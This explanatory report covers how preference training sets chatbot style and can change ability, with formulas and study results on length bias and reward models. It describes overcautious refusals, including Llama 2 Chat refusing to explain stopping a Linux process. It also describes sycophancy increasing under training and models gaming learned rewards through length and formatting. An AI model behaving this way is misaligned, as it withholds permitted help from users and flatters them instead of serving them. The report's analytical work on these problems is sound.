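# How preference training shapes a chatbot's style, caution and apparent ability

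## What response style is and how preference training sets it

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, programs that produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train a language model to predict a huge amount of existing text, then train it again to act as an assistant. Much of this second stage is preference training, in which a person or another AI model judges which of two answers is better, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like the ones judged better. Because the judges respond to how an answer reads as well as to its content, preference training determines much of a chatbot's style, including how long and how warm its answers are and whether it answers at all.

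An everyday computing question shows how much manner can vary. In Linux, an operating system, a running program is a "process" and stopping one by force is "killing" it. A user with a frozen program asks how to kill a Linux process, and a chatbot might reply in any of four ways:

- It refuses. Meta's Llama 2 Chat did this in 2023, in a reply that Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, reproduces: the model would not help to "harm or destroy Linux processes or any other living being".
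- It lectures, with a paragraph on data loss and proper authorization, and gives the command underneath.
- It pads. The user gets a definition of a process, a headed section on each of five ways to stop one and an offer of further help, with the right command somewhere in the middle.
- It answers directly: find the process's number with `ps`, type `kill` and that number, and try `kill -9` if the program ignores the request.

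The lecture, the padded reply and the direct one all contain the same correct command. They differ in response style, which is how a model presents its answers, including their length, layout, wording, tone and hedging, and how readily it gives them. Style is separate from ability, which is whether the model can produce correct content for the task.

Style and ability are hardest to tell apart when a model refuses. Readiness to answer is part of style, but a user who gets a refusal can't tell whether the model knows the answer. Later in its reply, Llama 2 Chat did recommend several tools, including `kill`, but only for gathering information about a process. It named the right command but withheld the instruction to run it. The refusal alone doesn't show whether the model could have given full instructions, but this could be tested, for instance by asking how to "stop" a process instead.

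The rest of this report addresses three questions. The first is what training for style rewards, given that few users would ask for padding. The second is how much less useful a model becomes when caution leads it to refuse or lecture. The third is when a change of style is mistaken for a loss of ability. Users and developers need to know this because a model that refuses or rambles can look much like one that lacks the answer.

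### The training stages

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The model learns to predict the next token across a vast corpus, and so acquires most of its knowledge and a wide range of styles, from manuals to forum arguments. It has no consistent style at this stage. Lambert gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has only been pretrained. It continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, online gambling law and a convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI with further training, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

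Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to answer a prompt and then stop. Developers collect example prompts with good answers, written by people or by other models, and train the model to reproduce the answers token by token. This stage can set the format, persona and usual length, because the model copies whatever the examples have in common. It is limited as a way to teach style because it shows the model one answer to imitate, but not which other answers would have been worse.

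Fine-tuning can also add ability, and how much depends on its scale. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes fine-tuning as eliciting and formatting what the model learned in pretraining. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a fully documented training recipe from Amazon, calls it a capability-building stage. That recipe used nine million examples, many of them long worked solutions in mathematics and code. OpenAI's InstructGPT, whose 2022 recipe was the basis for ChatGPT's, used about ten thousand.

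The developer next collects comparisons, in which a rater (a person or an AI model) reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Comparisons are useful for qualities that are hard to define. For example, most people can tell which of two replies to a panicking student is kinder, even though few could define kindness precisely enough for a program. The developer then trains a reward model on these choices to predict how much raters would like a given answer to a prompt. The reward model is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a small extra layer that outputs this prediction as a single number.

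In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes its own answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot's parameters (the numbers inside it that training can change) to make high-scoring answers more likely. The whole process of collecting comparisons, training a reward model and applying reinforcement learning is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert stresses two differences from fine-tuning. The score applies to the whole response, and training pushes the model away from bad answers as well as towards good ones. RLHF can therefore change properties of a whole answer, such as its length, warmth and number of caveats, and whether the chatbot answers at all.

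The effect is easy to see in models that share a pretrained base. In an appendix to the textbook, Lambert prints two answers to the question of what RLHF is, both from a 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, one after fine-tuning only and one after preference training. The fine-tuned model wrote four paragraphs of plain prose. The preference-trained model gave much the same facts, but with a numbered list, bold labels and separate lists of applications and challenges. Its answer was also longer, even though the developers had used a version of preference training designed to control length.

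### Whether preference training changes only style

Examples like this one gave RLHF a reputation as "just style transfer". The 2023 paper *LIMA* proposed a strong version of this view, the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which says that a model learns its knowledge and abilities almost entirely in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which format to use with people. If that were right, a change in preference training could never reduce a model's abilities, and anyone who complained that it had would be mistaking a change in style for a loss of ability.

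Preference training can change a model's ability as well as its style. Lambert's *Lecture 9*, from a 2026 course on the subject, says the Tülu 3 preference stage made the model chattier and improved its scores in mathematics, coding and instruction-following, and describes both as gains. Meta's explanation for similar gains in Llama 3, quoted in Interconnects' *How RLHF works, part 2*, is that the model would sometimes produce the right reasoning for a hard question without being able to select it, and training on preference rankings taught it to do so. But the Qwen team at Alibaba reported in 2023 that preference training raised people's ratings of its models and lowered the models' benchmark scores.

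These results better fit a narrower claim, which *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, makes: preference training reweights behavior the model can already produce. Reweighting adds little knowledge, but it determines which of the model's possible answers a user gets. If correct answers become rare, the model is less capable for the user, even if it can still produce them.

### The formulas

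Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B as

P(A ≻ B | x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here x is the prompt, r(x, A) and r(x, B) are the rewards of the two answers, and P(A ≻ B | x) is the probability that A wins. The logistic function σ turns any number z into a probability, and e is about 2.718. A has a 50% chance of winning when the rewards are equal, 73% when its reward is one point higher, and 95% when it is three points higher. The developer trains the reward model by adjusting it to minimize the average of −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), which tends to give the answers raters chose higher rewards than the ones they rejected.

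A reward model's predictions depend only on the difference between rewards. Adding ten points to every score would change none of them, so a single score means nothing on its own. When Chang and colleagues ran one open reward model over several public datasets, the preferred answers in a collection of short dialogues averaged −4.23, while the rejected answers in a collection from Arena, a site where users compare anonymous chatbots, averaged 12.08. They warn against ranking the datasets by these averages.

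The reinforcement learning stage then looks for the chatbot π that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π is the chatbot in training, treated as a set of probabilities over possible answers, and y is an answer it gives to prompt x. E[r(x, y)] is the average reward over many prompts and answers. π_ref is the reference model, normally the chatbot as it was before this stage. KL(π ‖ π_ref), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the chatbot's own answers, and it grows as the new probabilities move away from the old. The positive number β sets how strongly that change is penalized. The product of β and the divergence is the KL penalty, which is meant to stop the chatbot from drifting into strange answers to increase its reward.

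This problem has an exact solution, which Lambert derives:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where π* is the best possible chatbot under the objective, exp(z) means e^z, and Z(x) is a scaling factor that makes the probabilities add up to one. Real training only approaches this optimum, but the formula explains a lot about style. Suppose that β is 0.1 and that an answer with bullet points scores half a point more than the same answer in prose. At the optimum the odds of bullets over prose rise by a factor of e^5, or about 148, so a mild preference among raters becomes a near-universal habit in the chatbot. An answer to which the reference model gave zero probability, on the other hand, keeps zero probability whatever its reward, which is the sense in which this training reweights existing behavior. The penalty also makes no distinction between kinds of change. It charges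 for a shift in probabilities, whether the shift removes a needless apology or a correct line of code.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) aims for the same solution without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Rearranging the formula to isolate the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) plus a term that is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when two answers are compared. DPO puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula and trains the chatbot directly on the pairs, raising the probability of each chosen answer relative to the rejected one, with π_ref as the baseline.

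### One number for correctness, tone, length and caution

A comparison records which answer the rater preferred, but not why. If raters prefer the direct reply about the Linux process to the lecture, the reward model may learn to favor replies that are shorter, omit warnings or sound more confident. Rewarding missing warnings could lead the chatbot to leave out a caution about drug doses that the user needs, and rewarding brevity could lead it to cut a six-step explanation to three steps. These qualities are also mixed together in real data. In the Arena collection that Chang and colleagues examined, preferred answers averaged 1,055 tokens and rejected ones 624.

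The reinforcement learning algorithm then receives only the total score. It therefore reinforces a point gained through length exactly as much as a point gained through correctness, and length is usually easier to produce.

Chang and colleagues saw such side effects when they trained their model to make its final answers concise, helpful and harmless. Training on one unfiltered set of prompts noticeably damaged coding and instruction-following. With a more varied set, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction-following got worse, because the reward model could not score those prompts reliably. The run they kept used filtered prompts and a penalty on overlong answers. Its win rate against a fixed older model, as judged by an AI model, rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. No benchmark they monitored during the run moved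 by more than 1.3 points. These results cover one recipe on one base model, and the team does not report how large the damage was in the failed runs. Still, the results are good evidence that training for style can harm ability and that careful choices of data can largely prevent the harm.

Some reward models score different qualities separately. *Multi-Head ProbeRM* (2026) scores an answer on five dimensions and averages the results, so a developer can see which dimension changed. Rubrics, which are written lists of criteria for an AI judge, also let a developer see changes in each part. But in both cases developers usually combine the scores into one reward before training, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes for rubrics, so a gain on one part can still offset a loss on another.

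### RLHF and automatically checked answers in 2026

Reinforcement learning can also take its reward from a program instead of a model of human taste. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks each answer, by comparing a final figure with the known solution or by running tests on code, and typically returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The learning algorithm can be the same as in RLHF, but the different reward changes what the training can shape. For the Linux question, a program could run the command from each reply and check whether the process stopped. The refusal would score 0, while the lecture, the padded reply and the direct reply would all score 1.

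Checked rewards thus don't directly guide style, so it can drift. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a model to repair faulty programs and told it not to rewrite everything from scratch. Under RLVR the model passed more tests but still rewrote the programs from scratch. Fine-tuning on human repairs produced small, human-looking edits that often failed to fix the bug. Their method multiplies the test result by a second score for resemblance to human repairs, and it raised accuracy from 50% to 65% while keeping the edits small. Chang and colleagues noticed a similar drift in conversation. Over fine-tuning and checked-answer training, their model's final replies grew longer without becoming correspondingly more useful, which was one of their reasons for adding RLHF.

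By 2026, preference training and RLVR had taken on different roles. Lambert, writing in November, assigns preference training mainly to style and to human preferences that are hard to quantify, and RLVR to mathematics, code and other domains with checkable results. RLVR and related reasoning methods are now the main area of innovation. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide from the same month, reports that developers often skip preference training for reasoning and agent work. Preference training remains in use for general-purpose chatbots. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data among the data used for reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) credits reinforcement learning with teaching the model to reason, and reports fewer refusals of harmless requests and fewer judgmental caveats than in the preceding models. The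 leading companies have not made public how they divide their effort between the two methods.

Open recipes give more detail, and several of them have moved preference training to the end. Tülu 3, in 2024, put it before checked-answer training. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes the reverse order, with a final stage for chat and style after mathematics, puzzles and code, and RLHF is the last of the eight stages in Rufus-Air. Chang and colleagues put it last because a chatbot can game a learned reward more easily than a test that code must pass, and a late stage leaves less time for this to do damage. They add that the order does not protect earlier gains, because every stage changes the same parameters. A developer who adjusts tone at the end still has to measure mathematics and coding again.

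## Writing the guidelines and collecting the judgments

Before anyone can compare two answers, the developer has to decide what counts as better. The leading companies now publish much of that decision as a behavior specification, a document describing how a model should act. OpenAI calls its specification the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. Raters then apply the specification to particular answers, but what they reward often differs from both the specification and their own stated preferences.

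### The written target

Both companies aim for something close to the direct reply to the Linux question. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) treats length as a trade-off. The need for useful detail or a finished product favors a longer answer, but redundant text wastes the reader's time and the developer's money. OpenAI discourages stock hedges, repeated apologies and reminders that the user is talking to an AI. It wants refusals to be short and nonjudgmental.

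Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) leaves more to the model's own judgment. Anthropic asks Claude to judge length by the user's underlying goals and unstated standards. It also asks Claude to be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic", to match its expressed confidence to the evidence, and to avoid being deliberately vague. It counts needless caveats, unrequested moralizing and refusals based on unlikely harms as over-caution.

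The companies differ more on the downside of being unhelpful. Anthropic holds that an unhelpful answer usually has a real downside, even when it is the right choice, so each refusal needs a justification. OpenAI comes closer to using a closed list of reasons for refusing a request. When it revised its document in February 2025, it intended one section, "Stay in bounds", to cover them all. A rater following OpenAI's document would therefore ask whether a listed reason applies, while one following Anthropic's would ask whether the likely harm outweighs the loss to the user. The two raters could pick different answers to a borderline request.

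Guidelines for style are also easier to override than guidelines for safety. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, separates fixed rules from defaults that users and developers can change. A rater therefore can't judge an answer's length without knowing whether the user asked for a short one. The defaults also change over time. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the August 2026 revision removed outdated guidance for models that predate reasoning, clarified how to handle false premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Judgments that raters made under an earlier version may still be in the training data and teach a style the company has since dropped.

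Written instructions can also have side effects. In its 2022 instructions to the people rating InstructGPT's answers, OpenAI asked for clear language, warned against long or rambling replies, and told raters to reward humility about what the model knew. The resulting model sometimes hedged on simple questions with one clear answer, and its developers suspected that raters had rewarded hedging as a sign of humility.

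Either people or a model can use a specification to produce training data. In May 2024, OpenAI announced in *Introducing the Model Spec* that it would use the spec to guide the researchers and trainers who produce RLHF data. Anthropic has Claude use the constitution to generate training data, including rankings of possible answers.

Neither route produces a model that follows the document perfectly. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models on 2,360 prompts written to probe the companies' published principles, with AI judges scoring the answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% on the constitution Anthropic then used, and GPT-4.1 averaged 79% on OpenAI's principles. The documents may cause some of the shortfall. Researchers at Anthropic generated more than 300,000 scenarios that set one value against another, and in more than 70,000 of them some models favored a value that others opposed. They found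 such disagreement a useful sign that the written principles contradict each other or don't settle a case. Raters fall back on their own taste when a document gives no clear answer.

### What raters ask for and what they reward

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared people's stated priorities with their ratings of chatbot answers. The data covered 1,396 crowd workers born in 75 countries and came from PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. Participants first rated the importance of various qualities of an AI's answers from 0 to 100. Helpfulness averaged 89.6, factuality 88.7 and safety 80.5. The survey did not ask about length, layout or refusals. Participants then held about six conversations each, some on any topic and others about their values or a controversial subject. At the start of each conversation, up to four models answered the same prompt,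 and the participant scored every answer from 1 to 100.

The analysis covered 29,347 answers from 21 models. Chen and colleagues measured 12 features of each answer, such as word count and number of list items, and estimated how each feature was associated with the score when the others were held constant. They compared only answers to the same prompt from the same person, and adjusted for which model wrote each answer and where it appeared on the screen. The table gives the change in score for an increase of one standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) in a feature.

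| Feature of the answer | Change in score, in points |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the prompt | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 |
| Coherence | +1.58 |
| Caution phrases, such as advice to see a professional | +0.05 |
| Refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers | −2.14 |

Length had the largest association with participants' scores of any feature, even though the models had instructions to stay under 50 words and the median answer was 57 words long. The association was modest compared with the typical gap of 52 points between a participant's highest and lowest scores in a conversation. It was stronger for long prompts and for controversial topics, where participants also penalized refusal language less.

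People's stated priorities did little to predict these weights. Across seven pairings of a priority with a related feature, such as safety with caution phrases or factuality with facts and figures, the average shift in credit was 0.09 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The clearest exception was that people who rated helpfulness as more important gave somewhat more credit for relevance.

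This doesn't mean that participants misreported what they wanted, since those who prioritized a quality did give higher scores to models that other participants perceived as strong on it. But readers judge a quality partly by features its name doesn't mention. Participants saw longer answers as more factual and answers with lists as more helpful. The density of numbers and names in an answer, which the researchers had chosen as a sign of factual content, had almost no relation to how factual the answer seemed to participants. A developer who asks raters to choose the more informative answer may therefore get the longer one.

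Participants' written comments were more useful on length. Using keyword rules, the researchers found that 24% of participants had asked at least once for a longer or more detailed answer, and 7% for a shorter one. People who asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight in their scores. Only 3% of participants complained about a refusal or an evasive answer, although refusal language lowered scores by about as much as lists raised them. These shares are probably too low because the rules miss many indirect remarks. They matched only about a fifth of the requests about length that a human reader found. Still, a team that counted only complaints would underestimate how much raters dislike refusals.

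People also differ in how strongly they prefer longer answers. The average weight on length was 0.23, with a standard deviation between participants of 0.17. If the weights follow a normal curve, as the researchers' model assumes, roughly one person in eleven prefers shorter answers. Six conversations are too few to identify them. Adding personal information improved predictions of a participant's choices by 0.13 percentage points at best, whereas a better model of everyone's pooled choices improved them by 1.11 points.

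These results show that raters prefer longer answers, but not how much of that preference is length bias, meaning a preference beyond what the content justifies. Nobody checked whether the answers were correct, and a longer answer may contain more useful content. Chen and colleagues found that length still had the largest weight, at 1.84 points, in later turns, where participants scored two answers from the same model, so differences between models don't fully explain the preference. The study covers short answers from 2023, about 13% of which stopped mid-sentence at a length cap. Its weights may not hold for the much longer answers of current chatbots.

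### What training does with these ratings

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models on the PRISM ratings and brought back 530 of the original participants, from 52 countries, to try them. Each person talked to four models side by side without knowing which was which. The first, the baseline, was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small chat model from Meta. The second was the same model after DPO on everyone's pooled PRISM ratings. The third added a learned representation of each individual's tastes. The fourth had no new training but received a description of the user in its system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation.

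Participants preferred the trained models from the first reply. They chose the personalized model's opening answer 31.8% of the time and the pooled model's 28.5%, compared with 22.0% for the baseline and 17.7% for the model with the user description. The ranking stayed the same after several minutes of conversation.

The trained models also gave longer first answers, averaging 355 characters, compared with 306 for the baseline and about 284 across the two models without the new training. Each additional 100 characters was associated with 1.57 times the odds of a participant choosing an opening answer. Kirk and colleagues therefore estimated each trained model's advantage over the baseline with and without controlling for length.

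| Advantage over the baseline | Without length control | With length control |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled model, odds of winning the opening choice | 1.31 | 1.02 |
| Personalized model, odds of winning the opening choice | 1.46 | 1.14 |
| Pooled model, odds of ranking first after the conversation | 1.60 | 1.19 |
| Personalized model, odds of ranking first after the conversation | 1.70 | 1.19 |
| Pooled model, rating after the conversation (0–100) | +4.33 | +2.54 |
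| Personalized model, rating after the conversation (0–100) | +5.78 | +3.26 |

Odds of 1.00 would mean no advantage, so length accounts for nearly all of the pooled model's advantage in the opening choice. More than half of its advantage in ratings remains after adjusting for length. The opening choice is the cleaner test because in a long conversation, people may talk more to a model they already like and get longer answers as a result. But adjusting for length can also remove too much. If a trained model adds a concrete suggestion, its answer becomes both longer and better, and the adjustment removes some of the advantage that came from the suggestion.

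An AI judge, GPT-5.4, scored the conversations on four traits from 1 to 10. Training raised relationship-seeking (acting like a friend rather than a tool) by 0.63 points, sycophancy by 0.50 and specificity by 0.46. Willingness to take a position fell by 0.11, and refusal rates did not differ between models. With length held constant, participants rated a conversation 4.88 points higher for each extra point of specificity, 2.25 higher for sycophancy and 1.11 higher for relationship-seeking. Training on the ratings thus increased specificity, which is clearly useful, but also sycophancy and relationship-seeking, which raters also like but which may serve users badly over time. The experiment did not measure long-term effects.

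### Confidence, layout and agreement

A confident tone can hide mistakes from a rater. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had models write answers of varying assertiveness and asked crowd workers to mark the errors. Compared with careful expert annotation, the crowd workers missed more factual errors when the answer was more assertive. A reward model trained on such judgments will therefore score confident false statements too highly.

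PRISM-X includes a newer and somewhat different test. Its score for taking a position rather than hedging had no detectable effect on participants' ratings once the other traits and length were held constant, and only a small positive effect on which model they ranked first. The conversations were mostly about values, emotions and controversies, where a firm view is not evidence of knowledge. Both findings can be true if confidence misleads raters on questions of fact but has little effect on their ratings on questions of opinion.

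Layout has a smaller but separate effect. In Chen and colleagues' analysis, lists and headings raised scores by 1.93 points with length held constant. A list helps when the user needs steps to follow, but the pooled weight is the same for those steps as for a condolence message in bullet points. A reward model that learns one general bonus for lists will apply it to both.

Agreement with the user also influences which answers raters choose. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues analyzed human comparisons that Anthropic had used for training. Whether an answer matched the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of the rater's choice. PRISM-X confirms the pattern with newer models and live conversations. It also shows that sycophancy can build up over a conversation, which a rater who sees only single replies will miss. When the model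 flattered the user, the user tended to become more agreeable in the next turn, and the model then flattered more.

### Choosing the raters

Crowd workers are quick to recruit and can be diverse, as PRISM shows. They usually have little time per item and may know nothing about the subject, so they rely on visible features such as how long or confident a response is. They are also inconsistent. PRISM-X participants rated and ranked the same four conversations within minutes, but the two methods gave the same favorite only 68.8% of the time.

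Experts can check whether an answer is right, so a confident tone sways them less. But their time is expensive, so developers get fewer judgments from them. Their judgments also reflect the habits of their profession. A lawyer, for example, may consider a qualification essential when a lay reader finds it evasive. Experts are most valuable where errors are hard to spot, but a developer who wants plain answers for the public still needs lay readers to judge the style.

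Thumbs up and down come from users who need the answer, and in far greater numbers than paid raters can supply. But each click rates a single answer, and without a second answer to the same prompt, a developer can't easily tell whether a user disliked the reply or was already frustrated with the task. Few users click at all, and those who do may differ from the rest. A thumb also records satisfaction at that moment, which favors answers that agree with the user. OpenAI had added a reward based on this feedback to its April 2025 GPT-4o update, which it withdrew because the model flattered users. Developers can instead watch what users do, but behavior often differs from stated preference. In PRISM-X, the model a person turned to first, or wrote to most, matched their stated favorite in only about 30–39% of cases.

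AI judges are cheap and can apply a long specification to every comparison. To test how well GPT-4o could replace their participants, Kirk and colleagues gave it each person's profile and their four conversations. Averaged over everyone, its rankings matched the human ones almost perfectly, though it swapped the top two models. It did much worse for individuals, picking the person's favorite 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Length, flattery and specificity affected its judgments about as much as they affected people's.

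GPT-4o's main additional fault as a judge was that it favored whichever conversation came first. It ranked the first of the four conversations as best 33.8% of the time and the last 15.0% of the time. When GPT-4o also held the conversations as the participant, the figures were 44.9% and 7.2%. For humans, they were 24.1% and 28.6%. Random ordering keeps this bias from systematically favoring one model, but it leaves noise in each label. A developer can reduce the noise by running the judge on each pair once in each order and discarding the pairs where its choice changes.

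An AI judge's stylistic biases can also carry over to the chatbots trained on its choices, because one judge can rate every pair in a dataset. Among many human raters, those who dislike bullet points partly offset those who like them. If a single AI judge slightly favours an upbeat opening and a summary at the end, nothing offsets that bias, and any chatbot trained on its choices is pushed towards both. Developers who use the same judge will push their models in the same direction, which is one plausible reason why chatbots from different companies can sound alike.

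A model passes on its style more directly when it also writes the answers in the training set. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned smaller models on ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated the results as close to ChatGPT, but the models improved little on targeted tests of factual knowledge and of tasks that the examples did not cover. They had learned ChatGPT's style far better than its abilities, and the crowd workers had not noticed the gap.

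### A check before training

A team can measure how much its raters reward style before it trains anything on their choices. Asking raters for their reasons is not enough. In Chen and colleagues' data, the reasons people gave closely followed the qualities they perceived and had only a weak relation to measured features such as length. The team has to measure those features itself and fit a regression to the choices:

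P(A ≻ B) = σ(a + b₁·ΔL + b₂·ΔF + b₃·ΔR + b₄·ΔC).

The left side and σ mean the same as in the Bradley–Terry formula. ΔL is the difference in length, measured in doublings, so it equals 1 when A is twice as long as B. ΔF is the difference in the number of list items, headings and bold phrases, and ΔR is the difference in the number of refusal and disclaimer phrases. ΔC is the difference in correctness, for prompts where the team can check it. If the team shows the answers in random order and labels the first one A, then a measures the preference for whichever answer comes first.

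The coefficients are in the same units as the reward in the Bradley–Terry model, so if b₁ is 0.5, an answer twice as long as its rival wins 62% of the time, with everything else equal. If the reward model learns the same half-point bonus, reinforcement learning can turn this modest preference into a near-universal habit of writing longer answers, as with the bullet points in the earlier example.

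Chen and colleagues' design suggests some refinements to the regression. Adding a term for the model that wrote each answer keeps a strong but wordy model from making length look better than it is. The margins of error should account for similarities among each rater's choices. Fitting the regression separately for each kind of rater and request also helps, since a preference for long answers may be reasonable for essay feedback but a fault for a Linux command.

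Longer answers may be better in ways that ΔC misses, so a positive b₁ does not by itself prove length bias. To test for it, the team can pad a sample of good answers with text that adds no information and ask raters to compare the padded and original versions. If the padded version wins more than half the time, the raters are rewarding length itself. The team can then explicitly tell raters to ignore padding, collect more pairs of similar length or use different raters, and rerun the regression on the new choices.

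## Training the reward model without rewarding length and layout

Even when preference data is collected carefully, the answers raters chose will usually differ in style from the ones they rejected. A reward model can use that difference as a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the raters' choice but isn't what makes an answer good. If the chosen answers tend to be longer, training gives length a positive weight, even on prompts where extra words add nothing.

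### How the shortcut forms

Suppose that part of the reward model's score is a term w·L, where L is the answer's length in hundreds of words and w is a weight that training can change. With the Bradley–Terry loss described earlier, one training step on a comparison changes w in proportion to

(1 − p) · (L_chosen − L_rejected),

where p is the probability that the model currently gives to the rater's choice. Each comparison in which the rater chose the longer answer raises w, and each in which the rater chose the shorter one lowers it. If the first kind is more common, w grows until the model's predictions match the imbalance. A better signal, such as correctness, could account for the same choices, but it is much harder for the model to compute than length.

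Collecting more preference data of the same kind doesn't stop a reward model from rewarding length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, point out that many different reward functions fit the same comparisons equally well, however many comparisons there are. Some of those functions reward length, and the data alone can't rule them out.

The imbalance can be large. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from the Skywork collection, which developers of open reward models use widely. When only one answer contained a list, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. A reward model with no other information would fit that rate by adding log(0.655 / 0.345), or about 0.64 points, to the score of any answer with a list.

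Suppose the reward model has learned to add 0.4 points per 100 words, and answer A is 150 words longer than answer B. A then gets 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 more points than B for length alone.

- If the answers are equally good, the difference in reward is 0.6, and A wins with probability σ(0.6) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.6)) = 1 / 1.549, or about 0.65. It should be 0.50.
- If A is worse by 0.5 points, the difference is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, and A wins with probability σ(0.1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.1)) = 1 / 1.905, or about 0.52. Without the bonus it would be σ(−0.5), or about 0.38.

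Even a probability of 0.52 is a problem, because reinforcement learning uses the scores themselves, and the worse answer now has the higher score. At this rate, 125 extra words cancel a half-point loss of quality.

### Tests that set style against correctness

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a reward model prefers a correct answer to an incorrect one when the style of each varies. GPT-4o wrote both answers for about 1,300 prompts in chat, code, mathematics and safety, except for the harmful answers, which came from an uncensored model. GPT-4o then produced three versions of each answer: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Comparing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt. A comparison is classed as easy when the correct answer has the richer style, normal when the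 styles match, and hard when the incorrect answer has the richer style.

In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct one-sentence answer about Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment about quantum superposition. It gave 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" changed to "entanglement", which makes it wrong. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence raised its score to 4.66, a change about twenty times as large as the one caused by the error.

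The table gives the percentage of correct choices for four of the nearly 40 models that Liu and colleagues tested. Guessing would score 50%.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 |
| BTRM Qwen2 7B | 90.7 | 69.7 | 34.5 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 |

The Skywork model had the best average score, but it did slightly worse than guessing when style favored the wrong answer. On these hard comparisons, it scored only 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code. SOLAR had the opposite bias and did better when the correct answer was the plainer one, so reward models can also wrongly penalize length and formatting. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and the differences in style were extreme. In chat, concise correct answers averaged 40 tokens and detailed ones at least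 351. GPT-4o may also have removed useful content when it summarized answers to make the concise versions. That could justify preferring the more detailed of two correct answers, but not preferring a detailed answer that is wrong.

Bharadwaj and colleagues compared how reward models and people respond to five style features, tested one at a time: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature they used 100 questions. A language model rewrote an answer to increase the feature, then rewrote the result to reverse the change, so that both versions in the pair were rewrites. Three people judged each pair, and the majority vote counted as the human preference. Four reward models trained on the Skywork data chose the longer version 60.1% of the time and the structured version 89.5% of the time.

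People also liked the structured versions, so the second figure is not as much worse than the first as it looks. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of the structure pairs, compared with more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness and 39.4% across all features. A strong preference for a style is therefore a bias only to the extent that it exceeds what readers want. The length pairs are also imperfect. In the sample that Bharadwaj and colleagues print, the padded answer about exercise adds that sessions should last 30 minutes, which some readers would find useful.

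*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests correctness more broadly. The reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%, and the best model averaged 84.1%. Two of the six domains bear on style. In one, the prompt includes a precise constraint, such as answering without the letter "u", and only one answer obeys it. The best model scored 66.3% there, and most of the leading models scored below 55%. The other, called Ties, uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. A model does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one, and if the gap between right and wrong is larger than the spread among the right answers. A reward model that gives a large bonus for an irrelevant feature would tend to fail the second condition.

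*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether reward models change their preferred style to suit the request. Each of its 1,097 items has four acceptable answers that differ in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure, and each answer has a prompt that makes it the best choice. For a question about armed robbery, a request for a precise legal definition calls for the terse, formal answer, while a talk for teenagers at a community safety workshop calls for the casual, wordy one. Among 24 reward models, the highest accuracy was 69.97% when choosing between two answers and 49.27% when choosing from all four. Language models wrote both the requests and the answers, so real users' requests may be harder or easier to satisfy.

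### Balancing the data and adding pairs

The simplest remedy is to balance the training data. If the longer answer won 600 of 1,000 comparisons, the developer can drop 200 of those 600 at random, leaving 400 wins for each side. This assumes the balance also holds within each kind of request. Longer answers could still win every comparison about essays and lose every one about code, and the reward model could learn both patterns. It also assumes the dropped comparisons held little information about when detail is useful.

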